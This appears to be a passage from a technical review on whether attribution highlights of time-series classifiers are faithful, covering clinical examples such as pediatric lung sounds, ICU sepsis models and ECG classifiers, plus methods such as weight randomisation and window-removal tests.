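Lyu tested the newer measures in *Did We Actually Fix It?* (2026). One of them, affiliation F1, rewards detections for being close to an anomaly. It gave near-top scores even to detections misplaced by four times the anomaly's length, and a single random run typically scored 0.68. Across 250 recordings, one random run rarely came close to the best real detector's score, but the best of three reached 90 percent of it on a quarter of the recordings, and the best of 41 did so on 98 percent. With two measures based on precision and recall, the best of 41 random runs reached that level on only 8 percent of the recordings.

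### Choosing a tolerance before seeing the results

Trying several tolerances and reporting the best one also raises the chance of a false positive. In the 600-second example, a researcher who tried all four tolerances in the table and accepted any result below 5 percent would find one by luck about 7 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the 5-second tolerance alone.

The tolerance should therefore come from known sources of error. For a tremor classifier, the clocks might differ by up to 1 second and two neurologists' marks by up to 1.5 seconds, and a five-second segment can place an event only to within 2.5 seconds of its centre. These add up to a tolerance of 5 seconds. If the errors are unknown, the researcher can measure them on a few pilot recordings and exclude those recordings from the final test. The plan should also specify any expected delay, whether the tolerance is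 wider on one side, and whether one highlight may match several events.

The researcher can then report results for the chosen tolerance and plot a curve for narrower and wider ones, always showing the chance level alongside. Suppose the ten highlighted instants produce 3, 3, 5 and 6 hits at tolerances of 5, 10, 20 and 30 seconds. From the narrowest tolerance to the widest, the number of hits doubles but the excess over chance falls from 2.2 to 1.0, so the evidence is strongest for close matches.

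The researcher can test the whole curve by repeatedly shifting the highlight track, recalculating the curve after each shift, and comparing its largest excess over chance with the largest excess in the real data. This accounts for having examined several tolerances. If the real curve stays at chance up to 10 seconds and rises sharply at 20, the highlights may have a constant delay. Plotting how early or late each highlight is would show the delay, and the researcher could then test for it in new recordings with a narrow tolerance.

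## Lung sounds and intensive care records: a match in time is not a cause

A highlight can fall within a narrow tolerance of the right event without marking the cause of the condition. The event may be a symptom of the illness, a doctor's response to it, or something that shares a cause with it. Two clinical studies, one of lung sounds and one of intensive care records, show this.

### In-breaths and out-breaths

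Heitmann, Glangetas and colleagues (2023) recorded the breathing of 572 patients under 16 at six hospitals in five countries for *DeepBreath*. Of these, 165 had no breathing problems. The others had pneumonia, bronchiolitis or a wheezing disorder (asthma or obstructive bronchitis). The team used an electronic stethoscope to record for about 28 seconds at each of eight places on the chest.

The classifier's only training labels were the patients' diagnoses. For every segment of about 1.3 seconds, it computes a probability of illness and an attention weight. The weighted sum of the probabilities is the result for the recording, and a further step combines the results of the eight recordings. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) for telling healthy patients from ill ones was 0.93 at the two hospitals that supplied the training data and 0.89 at the other four.

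Doctors marked the in-breaths and out-breaths in the recordings from Geneva, which had 120 patients. The researchers then compared the attention on the two phases:

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{out}} - \alpha_{\text{in}}}{\max(\alpha_{\text{out}}, \alpha_{\text{in}})}$$

Here $\alpha_{\text{out}}$ is the average attention weight during out-breaths and $\alpha_{\text{in}}$ the average during in-breaths. If these are 0.012 and 0.009, the mean-attention difference (MAD) is 0.25. A positive value means more attention on the out-breath.

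| Recordings | Phase with more attention | Explanation by Heitmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy patients | Neither | No reason to prefer one phase |
| Most of the diseases | Out-breath | Abnormal sounds are more common on the out-breath |
| One patient with asthma | In-breath | Asthma can cause wheezing in both phases, and the in-breath wheeze may be more distinctive |
| One patient with obstructive bronchitis | Start of the out-breath | Doctors expect wheezing there |

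The difference between healthy and ill patients is the best evidence here. The asthma example is weak, because attention on the out-breath would have fitted what doctors know about asthma just as well. Only four patients in Geneva had bronchiolitis, too few to say much about that disease.

A breath phase is also long enough for an attention peak to land in it by chance. Heitmann and colleagues cite a resting adult's rhythm of about two seconds in and three seconds out. At that rhythm, a randomly placed peak falls on the out-breath 60 percent of the time. The MAD averages attention within each phase, so random attention gives a value near zero however long the phases are. But a child who takes 40 breaths a minute completes each one in 1.5 seconds, so a single segment covers most of both phases.

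### Symptoms and background noise

Even if the attention falls on a wheeze, the wheeze is a symptom, like the shaking in Parkinson's disease. Asthma narrows the airways, and air whistles as it passes through them.

A lung sound can still cause the label even if it doesn't cause the disease. Paediatricians made the diagnoses after listening to the patients' lungs, and when they had no X-ray, they could diagnose pneumonia from audible crackles. A classifier that highlights crackles may therefore have learned part of the doctors' rule for diagnosing pneumonia.

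Background noise could match a diagnosis because hospitals differ in both their noise and their mix of patients. Heitmann and colleagues found that a model could learn to tell where a recording came from with fairly high accuracy. In Geneva, 66 of the 120 patients had a wheezing disorder. In Porto Alegre, Brazil, only 21 of 283 did, plus some of the 53 whose doctors did not distinguish it from bronchiolitis. If a fan hummed in the Geneva clinic, its sound would therefore be associated with wheezing disorders.

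The researchers reduced this risk by sampling the hospitals evenly during training. The AUC of their classifier for wheezing disorders still dropped from 0.91 to 0.74 at the other hospitals, although noise is only one possible reason. The AUC dropped much less for the classifier for healthy and ill patients, which supplied the attention weights. Those weights were also higher during the out-breath in ill patients. This makes a steady hum a less likely explanation, because a hum would be present in both phases of breathing and in healthy patients too.

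The team recorded all the lung sounds before treatment, so the highlights cannot mark the effects of drugs given at the hospital. Highlights in intensive care records could mark such effects.

### Drugs in intensive care records

*An attention based deep learning model of clinical events* (Kaji, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used data from 56,841 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. The researchers trained separate models to predict sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), heart attack and the use of vancomycin, an antibiotic. Each model took up to 225 values a day, including laboratory results, vital signs and drugs, for up to 14 days. The models make a prediction for each day rather than one for the whole stay, but their highlights raise the same question about causes.

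When the models used only earlier days to predict the next day, the AUC was 0.876 for sepsis, 0.823 for heart attack and 0.833 for vancomycin. However, only 2 percent of the heart attack model's positive predictions were correct.

Each input variable has its own attention weights, which add up to 1 over the days of the stay. These weights show on which days a variable counted most, but they are a poor guide to which variable counted most. A drug with half its weight on the first day may affect the prediction less than a blood value whose weight is spread evenly.

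On average, attention was highest in the first days. Kaji and colleagues explain that the day an event begins is critical for predicting the days that follow. The pattern may also have a simpler explanation, at least partly, which is that the early days held more of the information. About two thirds of the heart attack days fell within the first three days, and the researchers filled the unused days of shorter stays with zeros.

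The highlighted variables are more informative. The first three rows of the table each come from one patient, and the last comes from averages over all patients.

| Prediction | Highlighted variable | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Nitroglycerin, on the same day | Doctors use it to treat heart attacks and chest pain |
| Sepsis | Ceftriaxone and ranitidine, in the days before | The first is an antibiotic; the second protects the stomachs of severely ill patients |
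| Vancomycin | Cefepime and phenylephrine, in the days before | The first is another antibiotic; the second raises blood pressure |
| All three | Highest haematocrit (the share of red cells in the blood) | Fluids given through a drip dilute the blood |

Kaji and colleagues conclude that the models exploited doctors' decisions, and that a model relying mainly on these would only repeat doctors' earlier assessments back to them. Excluding vancomycin from the vancomycin model's inputs did not stop that model from exploiting doctors' decisions, because other drugs indicated that doctors were already treating an infection.

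### From illness to record

In the probable causal chain behind the ceftriaxone highlight, an infection gives the patient a fever and low blood pressure. A doctor suspects sepsis and prescribes ceftriaxone, a nurse gives it, and the dose enters the record. The model then uses the dose to predict sepsis.

A highlight on that dose matches a real event and may correctly show what the model relied on. But the dose was a response to the illness. Deleting it from the record might lower the predicted risk of sepsis, even though withholding it from the patient would probably raise the actual risk.

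Ranitidine can predict sepsis without causing it or being a response to it, because severe illness leads doctors to prescribe the drug to protect the stomach and also makes sepsis more likely. The timing of the highlighted nitroglycerin is harder to determine. The data have one entry per day, so they cannot show whether the drug was given before or after the blood test that defined the heart attack.

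### Predicting from what doctors do

Later work shows how much of a model's accuracy can come from such traces. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted deaths in hospital from diagnosis codes alone, with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.98. Hospitals finalise these codes after discharge, and some of the strongest predictors were the codes for brain death, cardiac arrest and palliative care. Of 92 published studies that predicted an outcome of the same hospital stay, 37 used such codes as inputs. *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) makes a similar point about doctors' notes, where a mention of comfort care follows a decision already made.

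The discharge codes are a case of leakage, because they give the model information that would not exist at the time of a real prediction. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, distinguish leakage from the subtler problem of a model relying on a doctor's suspicions. A model can legitimately use an order for a blood test if the order is in the record at prediction time. But the order exists because a doctor already suspects something, and the model may do worse when no doctor suspects anything.

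Removing the orders from the inputs is not enough, because doctors and nurses also measure a patient more often when they are worried. Hendel (2026), in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, predicted sepsis 12 hours ahead from only the hour of the stay and the number of recent measurements. The AUC was 0.761 without any clinical values, and adding them raised it by only 0.018. The gain may be small because the values carry much of the same information as the counts, so it doesn't show that the values are useless. But a highlight on a burst of measurements could closely match a patient's decline and still mark the staff's reaction to it.

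### Timing relative to onset

One way to separate an illness from the response to it is to test a model only on the time before doctors acted. Two versions of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system used in hundreds of US hospitals, have been tested this way. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which the original version's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, below chance.

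The updated version did much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems. The AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they used only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (which can reveal poor blood supply to the tissues).

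Dutta and colleagues tested the updated version at another health system and found an AUC of 0.89. The AUC did not fall when they used only predictions made before orders for cultures or antibiotics, but it dropped to 0.75 when they used only those made before the first lactate order. Under that restriction, their measure of precision rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that the mix of patients also changed. The drop therefore can't show how much the model relied on doctors' suspicion, and Yang and colleagues warn against reading such differences that way.

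Doctors' actions can also be part of the label. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics, so a highlight that correctly marked untreated sepsis would count as a false alarm.

Yang and colleagues propose a reference for the timing of a single warning that does not depend on what doctors did next. Reviewers see the record only up to a given hour and judge whether the patient's condition has already changed recognisably. Suppose they answer no for the record up to 6:00 and yes for the record up to 12:00, and doctors order the first lactate test at 15:00. A warning at 13:00 came after the change was recognisable but before the recorded response. A warning at 9:00 could have come before or after the change became recognisable, and one at 16:00 may reflect the test order.

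The same reference would work for highlights. A highlight at 13:00 cannot mark the lactate order, although it could still reflect an unrecorded suspicion. Timing can also rule out causes, because something that begins after the illness cannot have started it. But something that comes before the illness is not necessarily its cause. A fever may appear hours before sepsis because the same infection produces both.

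### Changing who gets tested

Researchers can also make randomised or protocol-driven changes to when doctors order tests, as Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) recommend in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*. For example, each hospital could start measuring lactate in every patient from a randomly chosen date. After that date, a routine test would no longer indicate that a doctor was worried. If a model trained on the new data still relied on the lactate tests, it would have to be using their results.

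This would separate the patient's condition from the doctor's suspicion, but it would not show that high lactate causes harm. To show that, researchers would have to lower lactate in randomly chosen patients, without changing much else, and compare their outcomes with those of the other patients.

### Hospitals with other habits

It is easier to get data from other hospitals than to run a randomised trial. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, trained models on 7,762 intensive care patients from one hospital. Pike started with each patient's latest values, then added trajectories (how the values changed over 48 hours), and then observation patterns (when and how often staff measured them). The table shows how each addition changed the prediction error, so a negative number is an improvement.

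| Test patients | Adding trajectories | Adding observation patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Same hospital, later years | −0.0136 | −0.0056 |
| 204 other hospitals | −0.0145 | +0.0011 |

The trajectories helped everywhere, but the observation patterns helped only at the original hospital, as one would expect if they reflected local habits. When Pike trained on data from many hospitals, however, the patterns also helped at hospitals outside the training data. A highlight that stops being useful elsewhere may therefore mark a local habit, but one that remains useful may still mark a habit that many hospitals share, such as giving antibiotics for suspected sepsis.

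Shahin and colleagues prove a more general limit. In their example, a model flags patients as high-risk at two hospitals, and it is wrong about 10 percent of the time at both. Sepsis kills 80 percent of the patients who have it, and 20 percent of the others die, again at both hospitals. The only difference is how common sepsis is:

| Per 100 patients | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
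| Patients with sepsis | 30 | 70 |
| Flagged patients with sepsis | 27 | 63 |
| Flagged patients without sepsis | 7 | 3 |
| Share of flagged patients who die | 67.6% | 77.3% |

A flagged patient is more likely to die at the second hospital, although the illness takes the same course at both. The same records would also result if the flag were always right and the second hospital gave worse care. More records of the same kind could not show which explanation is true, but giving every patient an accurate sepsis test could.

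## Testing the highlights against the model itself

A highlight can correctly mark the time of a real event even if the model never used that event. Researchers cannot detect this by comparing highlights with outside evidence, so they also need to experiment on the model.

### Four combinations

A highlight can match the reference or miss it, and in either case the model may or may not have used the highlighted window. In these examples, a classifier has labelled a wrist recording "tremor", and the reference is the marks a neurologist made from video.

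| | Model used the highlighted window | Model did not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight matches the marks | The model detected the shaking, and the method highlighted it | The model relied on a faint rhythm elsewhere, and the method highlighted the shaking because it was the largest movement |
| Highlight misses the marks | The model relied on a rattling sensor, and the method highlighted the rattle | The model detected the shaking, but the method highlighted the padding at the end of the recording |

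Comparing the highlight with the marks shows which row a recording belongs in, but not which column. So neither a match nor a mismatch shows whether the highlight is faithful. A faithful highlight on the rattle doesn't match the marks, yet it is the one an engineer most needs to see.

A faithful highlight may miss the reference for reasons other than a shortcut such as the rattle. The model may have found a sign that nobody recorded, such as a tremor too slight to see on video. The signs may also be redundant. If the hand shakes at 20 seconds and again at 40, the model may need only the later episode.

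In *Don't Get Me Wrong*, Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) scored nine attribution methods for time series in six ways, including agreement with the expected location, faithfulness in a perturbation test, and dependence on the network's weights. They found that each score was independent of the others, so a method that did well on location was no more likely to do well on faithfulness. They also warned that checking highlights against an expected location can hide a model's reliance on spurious cues.

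### Pitfalls described for graph networks

Faber and colleagues set out many of these problems in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). They studied graph networks, which classify data made of points and links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Researchers often test explanations of these networks by planting a small pattern in a random graph and checking whether the explanation finds it. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises the pitfalls, and each has a counterpart in recordings:

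| Pitfall | Counterpart in recordings |
|---|---|
| The network answers "class 0" by default and looks only for signs of class 1 | A classifier answers "no tremor" unless it detects shaking, so no window drives that answer |
| Part of the planted pattern is enough for the right answer | Two seconds of a ten-second tremor are enough |
| A trivial rule, such as marking the nearest points, also finds the pattern | A method that always marks the middle finds a beat that is always in the middle |
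| The network performs poorly, or its design makes it process other parts of the graph | A weak classifier, or one that mixes information across time, has no clean window to highlight |

*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) gives an example of redundant evidence. The planted pattern is a house made of a square and a triangle, but either shape alone leads to the correct prediction almost as reliably. An explanation that marks only the triangle would lose points for missing the square, even if the network never needed the square. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) concludes that scoring an explanation against the planted pattern is incorrect when the network does not rely on that pattern.

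Faber and colleagues also criticise removal tests. Suppose a graph belongs to a class if it contains pattern A or pattern B, and one graph contains both. Removing either pattern leaves the output unchanged, so each looks unimportant even though the network uses both. They recommend carefully designed simulated data instead and built three such datasets, but no method they tested did well on all three.

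However, simulated data can't show what a particular classifier of real heart recordings has learned, so researchers still have to experiment on the classifier itself.

### Twelve methods on 90 heart classifiers

Arends and colleagues ran four such experiments. They used 873,710 heart recordings from 192,257 patients of a hospital in Utrecht, with each recording reduced to one representative beat. For each of nine diagnoses, including atrial fibrillation and the two bundle branch blocks, they trained the same network ten times from different random starting weights. The average AUC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. They then applied 12 attribution methods to these 90 models and produced more than 1.5 million highlight maps.

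Nearly all the beats went into training, and the test set had 1,351 recordings from 250 patients. A single beat also doesn't show the spacing between beats, so the results may not carry over to classifiers that receive whole recordings.

Arends and colleagues first compared the maps that different methods produced for the same model and the same beat. Some closely related methods agreed almost perfectly, such as GradientSHAP and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, which had a correlation of 0.96. Correlations between families of methods were uniformly low, and even within the Grad-CAM family most were below 0.10. The researchers do not consider this disagreement an error, because the methods measure different quantities. But someone who finds a match with one method can't assume that another would find it too.

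They next compared maps from the ten training runs of each network. The average correlation was 0.82 for SmoothGrad and 0.29 for Guided GradCAM, which combines Grad-CAM with a modified gradient. Most methods fell between 0.41 and 0.65. Even for normal rhythm, where one would expect few relevant segments, the average over all methods was 0.57.

These figures are hard to interpret alone. Arends and colleagues point out that networks with different starting weights can learn different signs and be equally accurate. Faithful highlights should then differ between networks. High agreement can also come from the recording, because a method that always marked the tallest spike would produce identical highlights for all ten networks. Anyone who compares highlights with a reference should at least retrain the classifier a few times and report the match for each version, since a single good match may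 be luck.

Highlights can also change when neither the model nor the evidence does. In *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, Balestra, Li and Müller (2023) placed the same stretch of signal at the start, middle or end of a longer window filled with noise, using networks trained on all three positions. On power demand data, the Integrated Gradients scores within the stretch had a correlation of 0.97 between positions for a network that processes the signal step by step, but only 0.03 for a transformer, a network built on attention. When the scores within a signal depend this much on its position, a match with the evidence at one position gives little reason to expect a match at another.

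### Why some highlights survive random weights

Arends and colleagues also tested whether the highlights depended on what a network had learned. They replaced the weights of one atrial fibrillation model with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the resulting maps with the originals at each step. Adebayo and colleagues had introduced this test for images in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They found that some popular methods produced maps strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained model.

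For the heart model, the correlation with the original maps fell within the first three steps, as fast as the model's accuracy. It ended near zero for most methods, but for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation it fell more slowly and stayed above zero even when every layer was random.

A fully randomised network has lost everything it learned, so the remaining similarity between its highlights and the original's has to come from the recording and network design they share. A tall spike produces large values inside a network even when the weights are random. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, calculate how strongly such values persist. Suppose one group of units is at least five times as active as another group of the same size, and random weights give the more active group a positive total contribution.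 The less active group's contribution will then exceed it at most about 6 percent of the time.

If a highlight on the QRS complex remains after the model's weights are randomised, its match with a QRS reference is weak evidence that training taught the model to use the complex, because an untrained network might have given a similar match. The method may still be working correctly, since the random network's output also depends on the QRS complex. The trained model may well use it too, but the highlight alone can't show that.

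Passing the test means even less, since meaningless noise does very well on it. Binder and colleagues prove this, and the reason is that a noisy map doesn't resemble the map from the randomised network. They also found that guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did poorly on the randomisation test but clearly outperformed gradient methods in a test that blurred the highlighted parts of images. They therefore recommend the randomisation test only as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the map, and advise against ranking methods by it.

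Keeping the signs of the scores can also help a method pass the test. Suppose a beat has heights of 1, 8 and 1 at three points, and the trained network's gradients there are all 1. Gradient times input gives scores of 1, 8 and 1. If random weights change the gradients to 1, −1 and 1, the scores become 1, −8 and 1. The largest score is still at the spike, but its sign has flipped, and over many random draws the positive and negative correlations cancel out. This may be why Integrated Gradients passed here, although Gumpfer and colleagues found that the size of its scores closely followed the height of the signal. Binder and colleagues cite a similar earlier finding that Integrated Gradients passes the test on images when the signs are kept but fails when they are removed.

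The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used image tasks designed so that several objects appear but only one determines the label, and both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed. Arends and colleagues randomised only one model, so the three methods that failed might have passed for some of the other eight diagnoses.

### Replacing the highest-scoring points

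In their last experiment, Arends and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring 1 percent of points, then the next 1 percent, and so on for 30 steps. The new values came from neighbouring points plus a little random noise. The table compares the result with that of the randomisation test.

| Method | Correlation after randomising every layer | AUC after replacing 30% of points |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Above zero | About 0.50 |
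| Plain gradient | Above zero | About 0.65 |
| Gradient times input | Near zero | About 0.65 |
| DeepLiftSHAP | Near zero | About 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | Near zero | 0.92 |

Most of the other methods ended at about 0.75. SmoothGrad failed the randomisation test, but replacing the points it scored highest reduced the model's performance to chance. Grad-CAM passed, although the model barely relied on the points it marked. If researchers ran only one of these tests, their choice of method would depend on which one they ran.

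Arends and colleagues interpret the Grad-CAM result as evidence that its highlights are only weakly linked to what the model relies on. That is probably right, but the shape of the highlights may also matter. Changing isolated points all over a beat could distort it more than smoothing over one block of the same total length. Löffler and colleagues note that perturbation tests favour methods whose highlights resemble what the test removes. Arends and colleagues report no curve for randomly chosen points, which would show how much damage is done by changing any 30 percent of the points.

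Arends and colleagues conclude that attribution methods should be used for exploration, with sanity checks for the task. They propose levels of explainability from 0 to 5 and place highlights at level 1, localisation. A highlight on the T wave, for example, could reflect its height, its shape or the length of the QT interval. A level 2 explanation shows how changing the recording alters the prediction.

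### A reply about clinical decisions

Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026) accept these conclusions in their published reply, *From signal to bedside*, but call for further evidence. They distinguish three layers of evidence: how well the model predicts, how faithful its explanations are, and how the explanations affect doctors' decisions. They propose randomised studies in which some doctors see only the model's prediction and others also see the highlights. These studies would measure diagnostic accuracy, whether doctors' confidence matches their accuracy, and how often doctors override the model's errors.

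They are right that faithful highlights might not help anyone. In an earlier usability study they cite, clinicians rated highlight maps at only 0.66 on a scale from −3 to +3. But studies of users' decisions can't replace tests on the model, because Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined system of random words and punctuation would improve those decisions without being faithful.

The reply also notes that the study used one hospital and one network design, so the instability may partly reflect those choices.

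### The dispute over attention weights

None of the 12 methods uses attention weights, which researchers have argued about since 2019. Jain and Wallace showed that large changes to the weights in language models could leave the prediction unchanged. For example, suppose a model describes each of two segments by one number and adds the numbers, weighted by attention. If both numbers are 1, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 1, and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The highlight moves from one segment to the other, but the output stays the same. If the numbers are 1 and 5, swapping the weights changes the total from 1.4 to 4.6.

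*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* recounts the rest of the early dispute. Serrano and Smith found it easier to change a model's decision by removing inputs with high gradient scores than by removing those with high attention. On the other side, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to give the same predictions with different attention weights. The alternative weights were closer to the originals than those of Jain and Wallace, and seemed to carry less information. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention is not the one true explanation of a prediction, but that nobody had ruled it out as an explanation. Vashishth and colleagues added that the earlier experiments all used one type of language task, and that attention explained more in others.

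Recent results on time series are just as mixed. *NVExplain* counts a forecast step as a pass if replacing the highlighted times changes the forecast by clearly more than replacing random or low-ranked times. On weather data, attention passed at 54.2 percent of steps, slightly more than Integrated Gradients (48.5 percent). On exchange rates it passed at only 13.3 percent, less than random highlights and far less than Integrated Gradients (83.8 percent). In *CVTA*, Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) masked the variables that a different forecasting model's attention weighted most. The forecasts became clearly worse, which they take as evidence of faithfulness, but their test covers which variables matter, not which times.

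Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, warn doctors against treating attention weights as importance scores. However, they say attention provided real insight in a model of anaesthesia depth, whose weights matched known changes in brain waves. This agreement with outside knowledge does not show whether the model depended on those waves.

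The dispute therefore has no general answer in 2026, and each model needs its own test. In multiple-instance learning, low weights are easier to interpret than high ones. A segment whose weight is practically zero contributed almost nothing to the summary, provided the network describes each segment separately. Otherwise, the descriptions of neighbouring segments may contain information from it.

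### Why a match still counts for something

Despite these results, matches still provide some evidence about the model. If a classifier never received event times but its highlights match them better than chance, one possible explanation is that the model uses the events.

How much a match raises the probability that the model uses a feature depends on how likely the match would be if it didn't. Suppose a researcher thinks a model is equally likely to use tremor or not, and expects a match 80 percent of the time if it does. If a match would occur only 20 percent of the time when the model doesn't use tremor, finding one raises the probability from 50 to 80 percent. If the attribution method tends to mark large movements whether or not the model uses tremor, and a match would occur 70 percent of the time when it doesn't, the probability rises only to 53 percent.

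Researchers can estimate the second figure by running the same attribution method on untrained copies of the network. Suppose tremor fills 10 percent of the recordings and the trained model's highlights have a coverage of 45 percent. If untrained copies reach 38 percent, training accounts for only 7 of the 35 points above the uniform level. Adebayo and colleagues also used networks trained on shuffled labels. These networks are an even better comparison because they have adapted to the recordings but can't have learned a real link with the label.

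If the match clearly exceeds both comparisons, the model has most likely learned to respond to something that happens at the time of the event. This may be a cue that accompanies the event rather than the event itself, as a lowered head may accompany lowered ears in horses.

### A match and model tests on the same highlights

In *Patient-level validation of a foundation-model pipeline for pediatric lung sounds*, Akbasli and Serin (2026) did both kinds of check on the same highlights. Doctors had marked the start and end of each breath sound in recordings of 736 children. The researchers cut out each sound, placed it in the middle of a two-second clip and filled the rest with quiet noise. One of their two models separated normal from abnormal sounds, and the other identified the type of sound. To make the highlights, the researchers covered parts of each clip and measured the change in the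 model's output.

| Measure | Normal or abnormal | Type of sound |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the clip that the sound fills | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Share of attribution inside the sound | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Extra effect of removing highlighted parts, compared with random parts | 0.114 | 0.182 |
| Correlation with highlights after randomising the output layer | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The highlights for "normal or abnormal" match the doctors' marks better, at 10 points above the uniform level compared with 4 for the type of sound. But the highlights for the type of sound do better on both model tests. With only two models, this may be chance. It still shows that highlights that match the doctors' marks better are not always more faithful to the model.

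For normal sounds, 67.9 percent of the original model's attribution fell on high frequencies that a filter had reduced to a faint residue. When Akbasli and Serin trained a new model without those frequencies, its AUC was practically the same. This shows only that a classifier can do without the residue. The original model may have used it while the new one learned to use a different sign, or the highlights may have been wrong. To find out whether the original model used the residue, one would have to remove it from that model's input without retraining.

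### Removing three windows

In a joint test, the researcher would leave the model unchanged and remove the highlighted window, the reference window and a control window in turn, restoring the recording after each removal. The control should come from the same recording and have the same length, a similar signal height and a similar distance from the ends, without overlapping the other two windows. Averaging the results from several controls makes the test less dependent on the choice of any one.

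The replacement for removed data needs as much care as the control. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) uses three replacements for the removed parts of a recording's description: zeros, uniform values, and the training average for the same position. It also removes parts in random and reversed order as controls. For raw recordings, a realistic stretch of signal is usually a better replacement than zeros. If the conclusion changes with the replacement, the test is inconclusive.

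The effect of removing window $W$, beyond that of removing control window $C$, is

$$E_W = \ell(x_{-C}) - \ell(x_{-W}), \qquad \ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the model's probability for its original label, and $x_{-W}$ is the recording without window $W$. Suppose removing the control window lowers the probability to 0.87, and removing the highlighted window lowers it to 0.60. The values of $\ell$ are 1.90 and 0.41, so the excess effect is about 1.5. The logarithm matters when a model is very confident. On this scale, a fall from 0.999 to 0.99 is larger than a fall from 0.90 to 0.60, even though the change in probability is much smaller.

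The results are easiest to interpret when the highlight and the reference don't overlap:

| Removing the highlight | Removing the reference | Removing the control | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large effect | Small | Small | The model used something outside the reference, such as a shortcut or an unrecorded sign |
| Small | Large effect | Small | The model used the event, but the attribution method missed it |
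| Large effect | Large effect | Small | The model used both windows, and the highlight is incomplete |
| Small | Small | Small | The evidence is redundant or spread out, or the label is the model's default answer |
| Large effect | Large effect | Large effect | The model is reacting to the replacement itself |

When the highlight and the reference coincide, removing either one removes both. If removing them has a large effect and removing the control has a small one, the result supports the top left combination, in which the model used the marked window. A small effect from removing them could mean either that the match was an accident of the attribution method or that the evidence was redundant.

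When a highlight only partly overlaps the expert's marking, the researcher can test each part separately. In the tremor example, the neurologist marked 20 to 26 seconds and the highlight ran from 24 to 30, so the researcher would remove 20 to 24, 24 to 26 and 26 to 30 in turn, each with a control of the same length. If only 24 to 26 matters, the model used the shaking and didn't need the rest of the highlight. If only 26 to 30 matters, the overlap is misleading because the model used something outside the period the neurologist marked.

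When all three effects are small, removing the highlight and the reference together can reveal the "A or B" problem. Suppose the probability stays at 0.90 after removing either window but drops to 0.10 after removing both. Either window was then enough without the other. The control for this step must also remove two windows. If tremor occurs in ten bursts, even removing two may change nothing. In that case, the researcher can copy the highlighted window into a recording from a healthy person. If the tremor score rises much more than it does for a copied control window, the highlighted window contains enough evidence by itself.

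A single recording can produce any of these patterns by chance, so the effects should be averaged for each person and then compared across people. The averages should include recordings that the model mislabelled. They should also be calculated separately for each class, because attribution methods can do well on one class and badly on another.

Removing a window tests everything inside it at once, so even a clear result doesn't show which part the model used. If the sensor rattled whenever the hand shook, removing those seconds would remove both the tremor and the rattle. To separate them, the researcher would have to filter out the tremor frequencies and leave the rattle, or the reverse. Removal can also miss evidence that consists of a duration. If the model relies on how long the flat stretch before a QRS complex lasts, replacing that stretch with a straight line changes almost nothing,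 because its length stays the same. The researcher could test this directly by moving the QRS complex 50 milliseconds later and checking whether the score for atrioventricular block rises.
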